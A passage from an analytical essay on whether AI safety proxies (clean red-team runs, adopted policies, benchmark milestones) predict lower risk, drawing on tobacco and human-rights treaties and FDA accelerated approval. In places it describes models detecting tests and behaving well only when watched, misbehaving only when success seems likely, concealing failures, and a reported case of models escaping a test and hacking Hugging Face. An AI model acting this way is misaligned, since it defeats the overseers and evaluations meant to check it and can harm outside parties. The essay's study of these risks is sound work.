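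When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials in which the event never occurs.

Kaur applies the calculation to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful replies in the test, the calculation puts its rate of harmful replies below about 1 in 174. A model at that limit would still give more than 5,000 harmful replies a day if people sent it a million such requests daily.

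A developer may instead want to know whether a safety technique has halved the rate of harm. Suppose the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The probability of seeing no harm in 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. Kaur divides the first figure by the second to get a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44% after seeing no harm in the 520 prompts.

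The same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.07 for a rate of 1 in 100 against 1 in 200, which is strong evidence. In Kaur's figures, the evidence weakens quickly as the harm becomes rarer.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean run of 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of this rate, against half of it, tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
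| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

These figures assume independent trials, so once the harm rate is known, the result of one prompt gives no information about the next. But test designers usually write prompts in families, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. For families of m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 91. In the extreme case, a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, so the 520 prompts amount to a single trial.

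The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur points out that harm could be concentrated in requests that are rare in the test but common in use. Without an assumption about how requests in the test relate to those in use, a test that finds no harm sets no limit on harm in use, however many prompts it includes.

Kaur finds that strong evidence takes less testing when the tests distinguish better between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one full attempt fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure is much weaker evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.67. These percentages are invented, and a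 real team's success rate would have to come from attacks on a model known to be unsafe.

Researchers can test an audit on models with planted flaws. If the audit finds most of those flaws and seldom reports a flaw in a sound model, a clean result is some evidence that a model is sound. The test overstates the strength of that evidence if real flaws are better hidden than planted ones.

### From small harms to catastrophe

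Reactor safety suggests the best argument for learning about catastrophe from small harms. The failures that would combine in a serious accident also happen separately on ordinary days. Many imagined AI catastrophes likewise require a model to exceed its instructions, escape notice and then get past whatever safeguards remain. Models already do the first two on a small scale. The risk can be written as a chain:

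P(catastrophe) = P(exceeds instructions) × P(escapes notice, given that) × P(catastrophe, given both)

If a technique halves the first probability and the other two stay the same, the product also halves, even if the last probability is unknown.

Forecasting how often catastrophes will happen is much less reliable. Suppose 100 incidents a year cause more than $1 million of damage, and the number a year that cause more than any larger amount is 100 × (amount/$1 million)^−k. An incident above $1 trillion would then happen about once in 630 years if k is 0.8, once in 10,000 years if k is 1, and once in 160,000 years if k is 1.2. Records of small incidents could easily fit all three values, and the formula might not hold for large amounts.

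The case against extrapolation is that a safety technique may well change the other probabilities in the chain. Suppose models exceed their instructions 1,000 times a year, 990 times clumsily and 10 times with enough skill to escape notice. A technique that prevents 900 of the clumsy cases cuts the total by 90% but does not reduce the danger, which comes from the 10 skilled cases. A model that misbehaved only when it expected to succeed might cause no small incidents before a large one.

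Four trials of the antiviral tecovirimat found no benefit against mpox, but the European Medicines Agency declined to apply that result to smallpox, even though related viruses cause the two diseases and the drug acts on both in the same way. Anyone who accepts the agency's reasoning should be equally cautious about treating success against small AI harms as evidence about catastrophic ones.

The objection is weaker when the small harm and the catastrophe have the same cause and differ mainly in how many safeguards fail. A model that carelessly attacks an outsider during a security exercise might do far more damage with better access, so training that removes the carelessness should reduce both risks. Extrapolating from small harms to catastrophes is least reliable for deliberate concealment, because the cases that matter most, those where concealment succeeded, are missing from the record.

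Developers could improve the evidence by recording which safeguards each incident got past and which one stopped it. If incidents fell from 1,000 to 200 a year, but the share that reached the last safeguard rose from 1% to 10%, close calls would double from 10 to 20.

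## Testing whether policy adoption predicts lower risk

A law or a company commitment can require developers to keep records of that kind, and funders often count adopting such a policy as progress in itself. Adoption is then a surrogate for lower risk. To validate this surrogate, researchers would have to show that organisations that adopt a policy cause less harm than they would have without it.

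### What a test would need

The standard method compares the change among adopters with the change among organisations that did not adopt:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose serious incidents fall from 10 to 6 a year at the average adopter and from 10 to 8 at the average non-adopter. The policy's estimated effect is 2 fewer incidents a year (4 − 2), because half of the adopters' improvement would probably have happened without it.

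The estimate needs many adopters, so that one unusual organisation cannot determine the result. Different adoption dates help, because organisations that have not yet adopted the policy can serve as a comparison for those that have. The non-adopters must be similar enough to the adopters to show what would have happened without the policy, and researchers must measure the outcome the same way throughout. Even a perfect study of one policy gives only one point on a trial-level graph, which needs dozens of points to be useful.

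### The tobacco treaty

Tobacco control comes closer to meeting these conditions than AI does. Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and by 2019 it had 181 members. Earlier studies had found that the policies it promotes, such as higher taxes and advertising bans, reduce smoking when fully implemented, but it was less clear whether the treaty itself made a difference.

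Researchers first had to compile the data. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* explains that, 15 years after the treaty, existing figures were generated by statistical models, owned by private companies, or scattered across national agencies.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, then used two methods to analyse the new dataset, which covers 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. They used an interrupted time series to test whether the pre-2003 trend in consumption changed afterwards. They also modelled how consumption before 2003 had depended on each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, and used this model to forecast consumption in later years.

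Neither method showed that the treaty had sped up the global decline in smoking. By 2008 the average adult worldwide was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the second model forecast, but the margin of error was 364 cigarettes. In 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in poorer countries smoked over 500 more.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that strict rules in rich countries may have led tobacco companies to move their marketing to poorer ones. If so, comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead, because a policy that shifts harm to non-adopters makes adopters look better by contrast.

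In a published response, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) largely accepted the result but objected that the study neglected the long-term value of treaties. All three worked for a foundation that received $80 million a year from the cigarette maker Philip Morris International.

A more serious challenge came from Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They studied smokers under 25 in 170 countries and compared the ten years after each country ratified with its trend over the ten years before. They estimated that the treaty had led to 24 million fewer young smokers, a fall of 15.5%, although the confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. They criticised the earlier study for using 2003 as its starting point, when only five countries had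 ratified, and for letting smoking habits from the 1970s influence the trend.

Hoffman and colleagues also ran their analysis from the year the treaty became binding in each country and still found no effect, which weakens the criticism of their start date. The newer study also has weaknesses. It uses data in which a statistical model fills in the years without surveys, and this can smooth out the sudden breaks that the method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys. Their global figure also excludes China, where smoking among young people rose from 10.7% to 13.1% in the decade after ratification.

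The two studies also disagree about where smoking declined most relative to earlier trends. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvements in low-income countries, while in high-income countries youth smoking fell more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. The studies measured different outcomes, cigarettes per adult and the number of young smokers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both also lacked a proper comparison group, since only 13 members of the United Nations remained outside the treaty by 2019. Each had to compare countries with a projection from their own past, and the results depend on how that projection is made.

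Paraje and colleagues' data suggest that tobacco tax rises are a better surrogate than ratification. In the 23 countries that also raised these taxes substantially, the share of young people who smoked fell 21.8% below trend, compared with 7.1% in the other countries. Governments that raise tobacco taxes may also be more determined to reduce smoking in other ways, but a funder would probably learn more from counting tax rises than ratifications.

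### Human rights treaties and a moving measure

Torture is harder to count than smoking because governments hide it. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years, using ratings of their conduct on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation.

In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. The advantage disappeared once Hathaway controlled for factors such as wealth, democracy, war and the previous year's rating. Ratifying most of the worldwide treaties then made no significant difference, and ratifying the conventions on genocide and torture was sometimes associated with worse ratings. Those two results depended on whether the analysis allowed for fixed differences between countries. The genocide result was significant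 only when it did, and the torture result only when it did not. Hathaway also found signs of better conduct among full democracies that ratified.

Hathaway offered several explanations for the worse ratings. Countries with poor records may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. More troublingly, a government may earn credit for ratifying and then face less pressure to change. Adoption would then cause a surrogate paradox, with the reduced pressure acting like a drug's harmful side effect.

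Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, replied that the human rights ratings had become stricter. They are based on monitoring reports, and monitors had come to expect more of governments, so a country whose behavior had not changed could receive a worse rating. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that ratified treaties showed more respect for human rights. Hathaway had measured ratification by the number of years since a country joined a treaty, which rises over time, as the monitors' standards did. Her control for a general time trend would have fully corrected for the rising standards only if they rose steadily.

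In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023) ran an experiment to test whether the people who turn reports into scores had caused the bias. They found no sign of this and concluded that the bias enters earlier, during monitoring and reporting. Changing the measure was enough to reverse the apparent effect of treaties, but this doesn't prove that treaties improve conduct, since ratifiers may still differ from other countries in ways nobody measured.

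The risk is greater for AI because some safety policies require developers to report incidents, which alone can raise the recorded count. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring old and new records against the same standard, or by using an outcome whose measurement the policy does not affect, such as the results of a test that an outside body repeats every year.

### From adoption to reduced harm

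A policy reduces harm only if the organisations that adopt it comply, complying changes what they do, and the change prevents harm. Suppose ten AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and a funder who counts adopters records ten successes. Eight developers run the tests, but five of them already did so, so the promise changes what three developers do. One of the three finds a serious problem and delays a release.

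Adoption of safety policies is easy to count. Fifteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous and what the developer would do about them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

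The number of adopted policies can stay the same while their content changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling, relative to 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Developers also added 173 commitments. Language models did all the repeat coding, and no second person checked the classifications.

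The most detailed study of compliance is already old. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

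A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. High scores can also mislead. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking audio and images, and every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which also helps sell the models.

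Outside checks on the safety frameworks were limited in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three reasons: most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. There is little public evidence on whether they do.

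California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version and a justification. In September 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described California as still deciding how to implement the law.

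Some of the evidence on compliance is confidential. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report quarterly on catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders cannot easily confirm such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. Developers can choose to grant access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when each let METR, which evaluates AI models, examine its most capable internal models for a report on these risks.

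There is much less evidence that AI policies change conduct. Wang and colleagues scored what companies did after signing, but their scores don't show what the companies would have done otherwise. Developers' internal records might show that a policy led to a delayed release or an added safeguard, but outsiders rarely see those records.

The clearest evidence on harm is a single case that fell outside a law. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the hack, so even perfect compliance might not have prevented it. The law may still have prevented other harms. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen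 SB 53 after the hack*.

### Why AI developers are hard to compare

The small number of frontier developers limits what any comparison can show. Suppose three of six developers adopt a policy and then have the three lowest rates of harm. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if the policy had no effect. If one adopter did slightly worse than one non-adopter, the result would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

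Developers also tend to adopt policies at about the same time. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and eight more signed in September, so the second group could serve as a comparison for only two months. Few harms would show up in that time, and developers also released new models and changed their safeguards for reasons unrelated to the commitments.

The early adopters were probably different to begin with. In Wang and colleagues' study, the July group scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Crediting early adoption for the gap would repeat the mistake of crediting a drug for the good health of the patients who chose to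 take it.

Laws do not solve this problem. A developer that changes its model to comply with California's law will probably release the same model everywhere, so people in other states cannot serve as an untreated group. Smaller developers outside the law's scope are also a poor comparison group, because their models are less capable and differ in the harm they can do. Researchers would also need a consistent record of harm, which current incident records do not provide.

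### Links that researchers could test now

Some of the earlier steps are much easier to study, such as whether requiring disclosure affects what developers disclose. Zhu made a first attempt by checking whether developers clearly identified each material change to their commitments when describing a revision. They did not clearly identify 60% of the changes across three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% across five revisions afterwards.

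These numbers are not enough to conclude that the law failed. Treating every change as independent gives a confidence interval for the difference of about −3 to +17 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because changes within one revision are related. The companies also differ between the two periods. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's figure rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison leaves out revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. With more revisions, researchers could follow the same companies for longer and include developers that the law does not cover.

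The wording of a duty to explain revisions may matter more than its existence. SB 53 requires a justification, which a developer can give without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. If a regulator adopted this rule, researchers could score revisions made before and after it in the same way. The EU's AI Office already receives the documents it would need.

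California's separate law on training data offers another opportunity because it applies to many more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published the required documents, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that the documents vary widely in detail and that Google's is brief and vague. A regulator could send a detailed template to a random half of the companies and compare what the two halves publish. This would be a randomised trial, but it would measure the quality of disclosure, not the level of risk.

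Researchers could also test whether developers comply with a duty to report incidents. They could collect incidents made public by others, such as victims or journalists, and check what share the developer had already reported to the regulator. A rise in that share would indicate better compliance even if the total number of incidents also changed.

Testing whether a policy changes conduct would require access to developers' records. An auditor could list every release decision a developer made in the year before and the year after it adopted a testing policy, and count how often a test result led to a delay, a new safeguard or a cancelled release. The auditor would also need to record how serious the test results were, because a more capable model could lead to more delays even if the developer were no more cautious.

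## Acting on a proxy before it is validated

Studies like these take years. In the meantime, funders must decide whether to renew grants, and developers must decide whether to rely on new safeguards. US drug regulators handle a similar problem with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on an unvalidated surrogate while it studies whether patients benefit.

### How accelerated approval works

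The procedure was a response to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while companies ran the long trials that normal approval required, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. The FDA issued the rules in 1992, and Congress wrote them into law in 1997. They cover serious or life-threatening conditions, generally where existing treatments leave a need unmet. A draft guidance document, FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), sets out the steps:

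1. The company runs trials that show an effect on the surrogate. The evidence for that effect must be as strong as for any other drug, and only the link from the surrogate to the patient's benefit may remain uncertain.
2. The FDA judges whether the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.
3. By the date of approval, the FDA sets the terms of a confirmatory trial, which can include recruitment targets and a completion date.
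4. The company sells the drug with a label that describes the uncertainty, and reports on the trial about every 180 days.
5. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. It can also do so if the company is slow to run the trial, if other evidence counts against the drug, or if the company promotes it misleadingly.

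*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), points out that neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is. The FDA calls it a matter of judgement. The best support is a trial-level association from trials of other treatments. Such data are often missing for rare diseases, so the FDA also considers animal studies, population data and how well scientists understand the disease. An effect on the surrogate can also be too small to count. The guidance rules out accelerated approval if a confirmatory trial is not feasible.

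For three decades, step 5 was the weak point because companies had little reason to hurry. A law passed in December 2022 gave the FDA stronger powers, which FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) calls regulatory "teeth". The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it can use a quicker procedure to withdraw approval. Companies must now report on their trials twice as often.

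Another FDA draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), explains what "under way" means. The trial needs a realistic completion date, progress and plans that make the date believable, and patients already enrolling. Otherwise the FDA generally intends to withhold approval, with exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that must wait for an event such as an outbreak. The rule exists because, once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients are much less willing to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

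### Thirty years of results

Accelerated approval brought early HIV drugs and imatinib to patients sooner. Imatinib turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though the gains were probably very uneven.

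Many other drugs given accelerated approval have less evidence of benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the uses and neither benefit for 19. The other seven had no results yet. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including at least nine for which no trial had shown either benefit.

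This is possible because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues identified among cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumour response, and one went ahead despite a negative trial. Cliff argues in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then struggles to get further trials finished or to remove the drug. Converting an approval on the basis of a second surrogate can therefore mean that research stops before anyone knows whether patients benefit.

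BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, a signed commentary, criticises the study for implying that drugs without a proven survival benefit are useless. A trial can miss a real benefit, for example because patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. Nobody has run a randomised trial of imatinib designed to detect longer survival, and nobody will, because doctors could not withhold such an effective drug. The commentary also argues that accelerated approval exists to let very ill patients take risks on promising treatments, so some failures are an accepted consequence of approving drugs quickly.

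These are fair objections to treating all 19 drugs as useless. They are less persuasive as a defence of the conversions, because few drugs are as obviously effective as imatinib. When a drug has a modest effect, patients still need a trial to find out whether it is worth the side effects.

Confirmatory trials can also run late. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* reports that companies had completed confirmatory trials for 139 of them, after four years on average, and that another 35 approvals had been withdrawn. Of the 104 whose trials were still incomplete in 2022, 35 were past their original completion date, four of them by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

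In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau, Hwang and colleagues examined 102 cancer drug approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun before the initial approval and 5.6 years if it had not. Some of that gap may exist because companies start trials sooner when they expect a good result. Conversion was also faster for drugs that lengthened survival. Tibau and colleagues advise doctors to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning.

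Outside cancer, more accelerated approvals remain provisional. *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) covers 50 products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, ten of them based on surrogate measures. Three had left the market, and 28 were still provisional.

A drug can stay on the market for years even after it clearly fails its confirmatory trial. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection to reduce the risk of preterm birth. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The new powers seem to speed up withdrawal. The myeloma drug Pepaxto was withdrawn seven months after the FDA proposed it, even though its maker appealed, compared with 30 months for Makena.

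Approving one drug on weak evidence can also lead to approving others. Eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raises levels of the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level before a benefit was reasonably likely, but patients in the trials reached less than 1%. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, partly because patients had no alternative. It then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, though one of its reviewers doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions. In November 2025, eteplirsen's maker, Sarepta, published confirmatory results for two of its drugs of this type. After 96 weeks, there was no statistically significant difference in stair climbing between patients on the drugs and patients on placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval.

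Tighter rules may matter less if companies can avoid them. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, which don't require a confirmatory trial. The share of approvals based on tumour response rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 43% in 2021–2025, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 19%. The rules for rare diseases, where confirmatory trials are hardest to run, are also changing. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA announced a new plan for reviewing drugs for these diseases.

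### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval is that of aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two identical trials to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would probably fail. The final data, which arrived after that decision, showed slower decline in one trial but not in the other.

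Biogen and the FDA then worked together to explain the difference. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the company and the agency in a year. Biogen and the FDA also wrote a joint briefing for the FDA's outside advisers. An internal FDA review later found the joint briefing inappropriate because the agency's own offices disagreed so much about the drug.

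The advisers met in November 2020. Ten of the 11 voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Five saw strong evidence that the drug affected the plaques, and six were uncertain. The FDA did not ask them whether the drug qualified for accelerated approval, because it was then considering only traditional approval.

On 7 April 2021 an expert council within the FDA looked unfavourably on traditional approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead, which it granted on 7 June. Senior officials argued that clearing plaques was associated with slower decline in the successful trial, that similar drugs showed the same pattern, and that patients badly needed a treatment. The FDA's statistical reviewer objected that the trials had tested the drug's effect on mental decline,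 and saw no compelling link between clearing plaques and helping patients. Three of the outside advisers resigned in protest.

Two large trials had already measured the final outcome for aducanumab and given no clear answer. Using the surrogate therefore saved no time and instead bypassed a disappointing result. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees listed using accelerated approval as a "salvage option" in this way among the signs that a drug will not do well later.

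The FDA first approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, which Biogen had expected to cover more than 85% of its target patients, agreed to pay only for patients in certain clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended ENVISION, the confirmatory trial that was a condition of approval, before it could show whether the drug helped patients. Biogen (2024) said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024) quotes the company as citing the time and money the trial would need, and the progress that rivals were likely to make before it finished.

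Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid plaques, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit within the year. This makes plaques a more credible surrogate, but it does not show that aducanumab worked. Aducanumab is also not typical of accelerated approvals. The inspector general reviewed 24 of them, including ten chosen because of complaints, and found serious concerns about the process in three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena.

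### How much failure is acceptable

The defence of accelerated approval, that some failure is the price of speed, can be put as a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that a drug works, B its yearly benefit if it does, and t the number of years by which early approval brings that benefit forward. Let C be the yearly harm and cost of a drug that doesn't work, and w the number of years it stays in use. Early approval is worthwhile if

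p × B × t > (1 − p) × C × w

Liu and colleagues found that, among cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Suppose 40% of drugs work and early approval makes them available three years sooner. If useless drugs are withdrawn after 9.9 years, a working drug's yearly benefit has to be about five times a useless drug's yearly harm for early approval to break even. If they are withdrawn after 3.6 years, the benefit only has to be 1.8 times as large. Faster withdrawal therefore lets a regulator accept weaker surrogates without doing more harm overall.

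The same trade-off applies to an AI safeguard that a developer adopts because of a test score. A wrong guess does little harm if the developer can drop the safeguard within weeks. But a developer who relies on it to publish a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have made, and so needs much better evidence beforehand.

### What AI milestones could borrow

A funder or developer could accept a milestone provisionally, as the FDA accepts a surrogate. Four parts of the FDA's procedure would carry over, each with some changes.

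Suppose an advocacy group persuades five companies to adopt its safety policy. The group and its funder should write down the final outcome in advance: which harm the policy should reduce, and at which companies. Otherwise, if incidents do not fall, the group can point to better disclosure or a sixth adopter instead, much as the FDA turned to plaques when the evidence on mental decline was disappointing.

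Patients avoid placebos once a drug is on sale, and AI has a similar problem. Once a developer gives a safeguard to every user, or every leading developer adopts a policy, no comparison group is left. A funder could therefore require a confirming study to be under way before counting a new safeguard or policy as a success. For a safeguard, the developer would need to have begun giving it to a random half of users. For a policy, researchers would at least need to have started collecting incident data from companies that have not adopted it.

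The confirming study must also measure something closer to harm than the milestone does. A developer who confirms one test score with another would repeat the weakest conversions of cancer drugs from accelerated to regular approval, in which the confirming trial also measured only a surrogate.

If applied strictly, the FDA's rule that a confirmatory trial must be feasible would exclude any milestone whose only purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe. A funder who finds this too strict could specify a nearer outcome, such as how often deployed models exceed their instructions, and acknowledge that no data support the rest of the argument for the milestone.

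Cancer drugs take about three years to convert from accelerated to regular approval, and an AI developer will have replaced its model several times by then. A deadline within the working life of the current model would be more useful, even if the study has to be smaller. The funder also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a result. An accelerated approval continues until somebody ends it, which is one reason companies lose so little when their trials are overdue. A funder can choose the opposite rule, so that support ends unless there is a result by the deadline.

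Someone should be able to withdraw support, and that person should not have worked closely on the project. The FDA officials who spent a year analysing aducanumab's data with Biogen were poorly placed to judge the drug afterwards.

Withdrawal should apply to the type of milestone as well as the project. The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to review its list of surrogates every year and remove those that fail. A funder could do the same with benchmarks. Otherwise a weak benchmark becomes a precedent, as the surrogate dystrophin did.

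### Who could withdraw support

The funder of a grant can pay in instalments and hold back the last one until the confirming result arrives. It cannot recover money already spent, so its leverage depends on the size of that final instalment. The programme officer who chose the grant will find it embarrassing to cancel, so a colleague or an outside panel should decide whether to do so.

Withholding funding can also end a good project. A senior FDA official supported approving eteplirsen partly because a refusal would have left its maker without funds for further research. A funder can reduce this pressure by paying for the confirming study separately, so that the team does not have to find money for a study that might end its own grant.

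For a safety technique, the developer's release committee has the most direct control, because it decides whether the technique counts as a reason to release a model. But the committee answers to a company that loses sales when a release is late. Large customers could provide an outside check, as Medicare did with aducanumab. For instance, a government department that buys access to a model could make part of its payment depend on a confirming result. Insurers could do something similar through their premiums, and a regulator could refuse to accept the technique as evidence.

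Control over a policy is more divided. A legislature can give a law an expiry date, so that supporters have to produce evidence to renew it. A regulator can revise its own rules, and a company's board can end a voluntary commitment. The funder of a campaign can only stop paying for it and stop counting each new adopter as progress.

Withdrawing a safety measure also has different consequences from withdrawing a drug. A drug that does not work still has side effects, so patients are better off without it. A safety test that has not been validated may still do some good, and ending it because a study ran late could reduce safety. Its main danger is false confidence, so in most cases only the reliance on it should lapse. A developer could keep running the test but lose the right to cite it as grounds for releasing a more dangerous model.

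### What reaching a milestone is worth

A funder also needs to know how likely a programme is to reduce risk once it has reached its milestone. In this invented example, a funder supports 100 programmes and expects 20 of them to reduce risk. Programmes that reduce risk reach their milestones 80% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time, perhaps because newer models score better on the test regardless of the programme.

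The milestone is reached by 16 of the 20 programmes that work and 40 of the 80 that don't. Of the 56 programmes the funder sees reach it, then, only 16 work. Reaching the milestone therefore raises the estimated chance that a programme works only from 20% to 29% (16/56).

In general, if p is the initial chance that a programme works, s the share of working programmes that reach the milestone and u the share of useless ones that do, then

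chance after success = ps / [ps + (1 − p)u]

The result depends heavily on u. In the table, p stays at 20% and s at 80%.

| Useless programmes that reach the milestone | Chance the programme works if it reaches the milestone | Chance it works if it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% |

Reaching a milestone is strong evidence that a programme works if useless programmes seldom reach it, and no evidence if they reach it as often as good ones. Raising the share of working programmes that reach it helps much less. If every working programme reached the milestone but half of the useless ones still did too, success would raise the estimated chance that a programme works only to 33%. A funder who wants to learn more should make the milestone harder to reach for programmes that don't reduce risk, even if a few good programmes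 then miss it.

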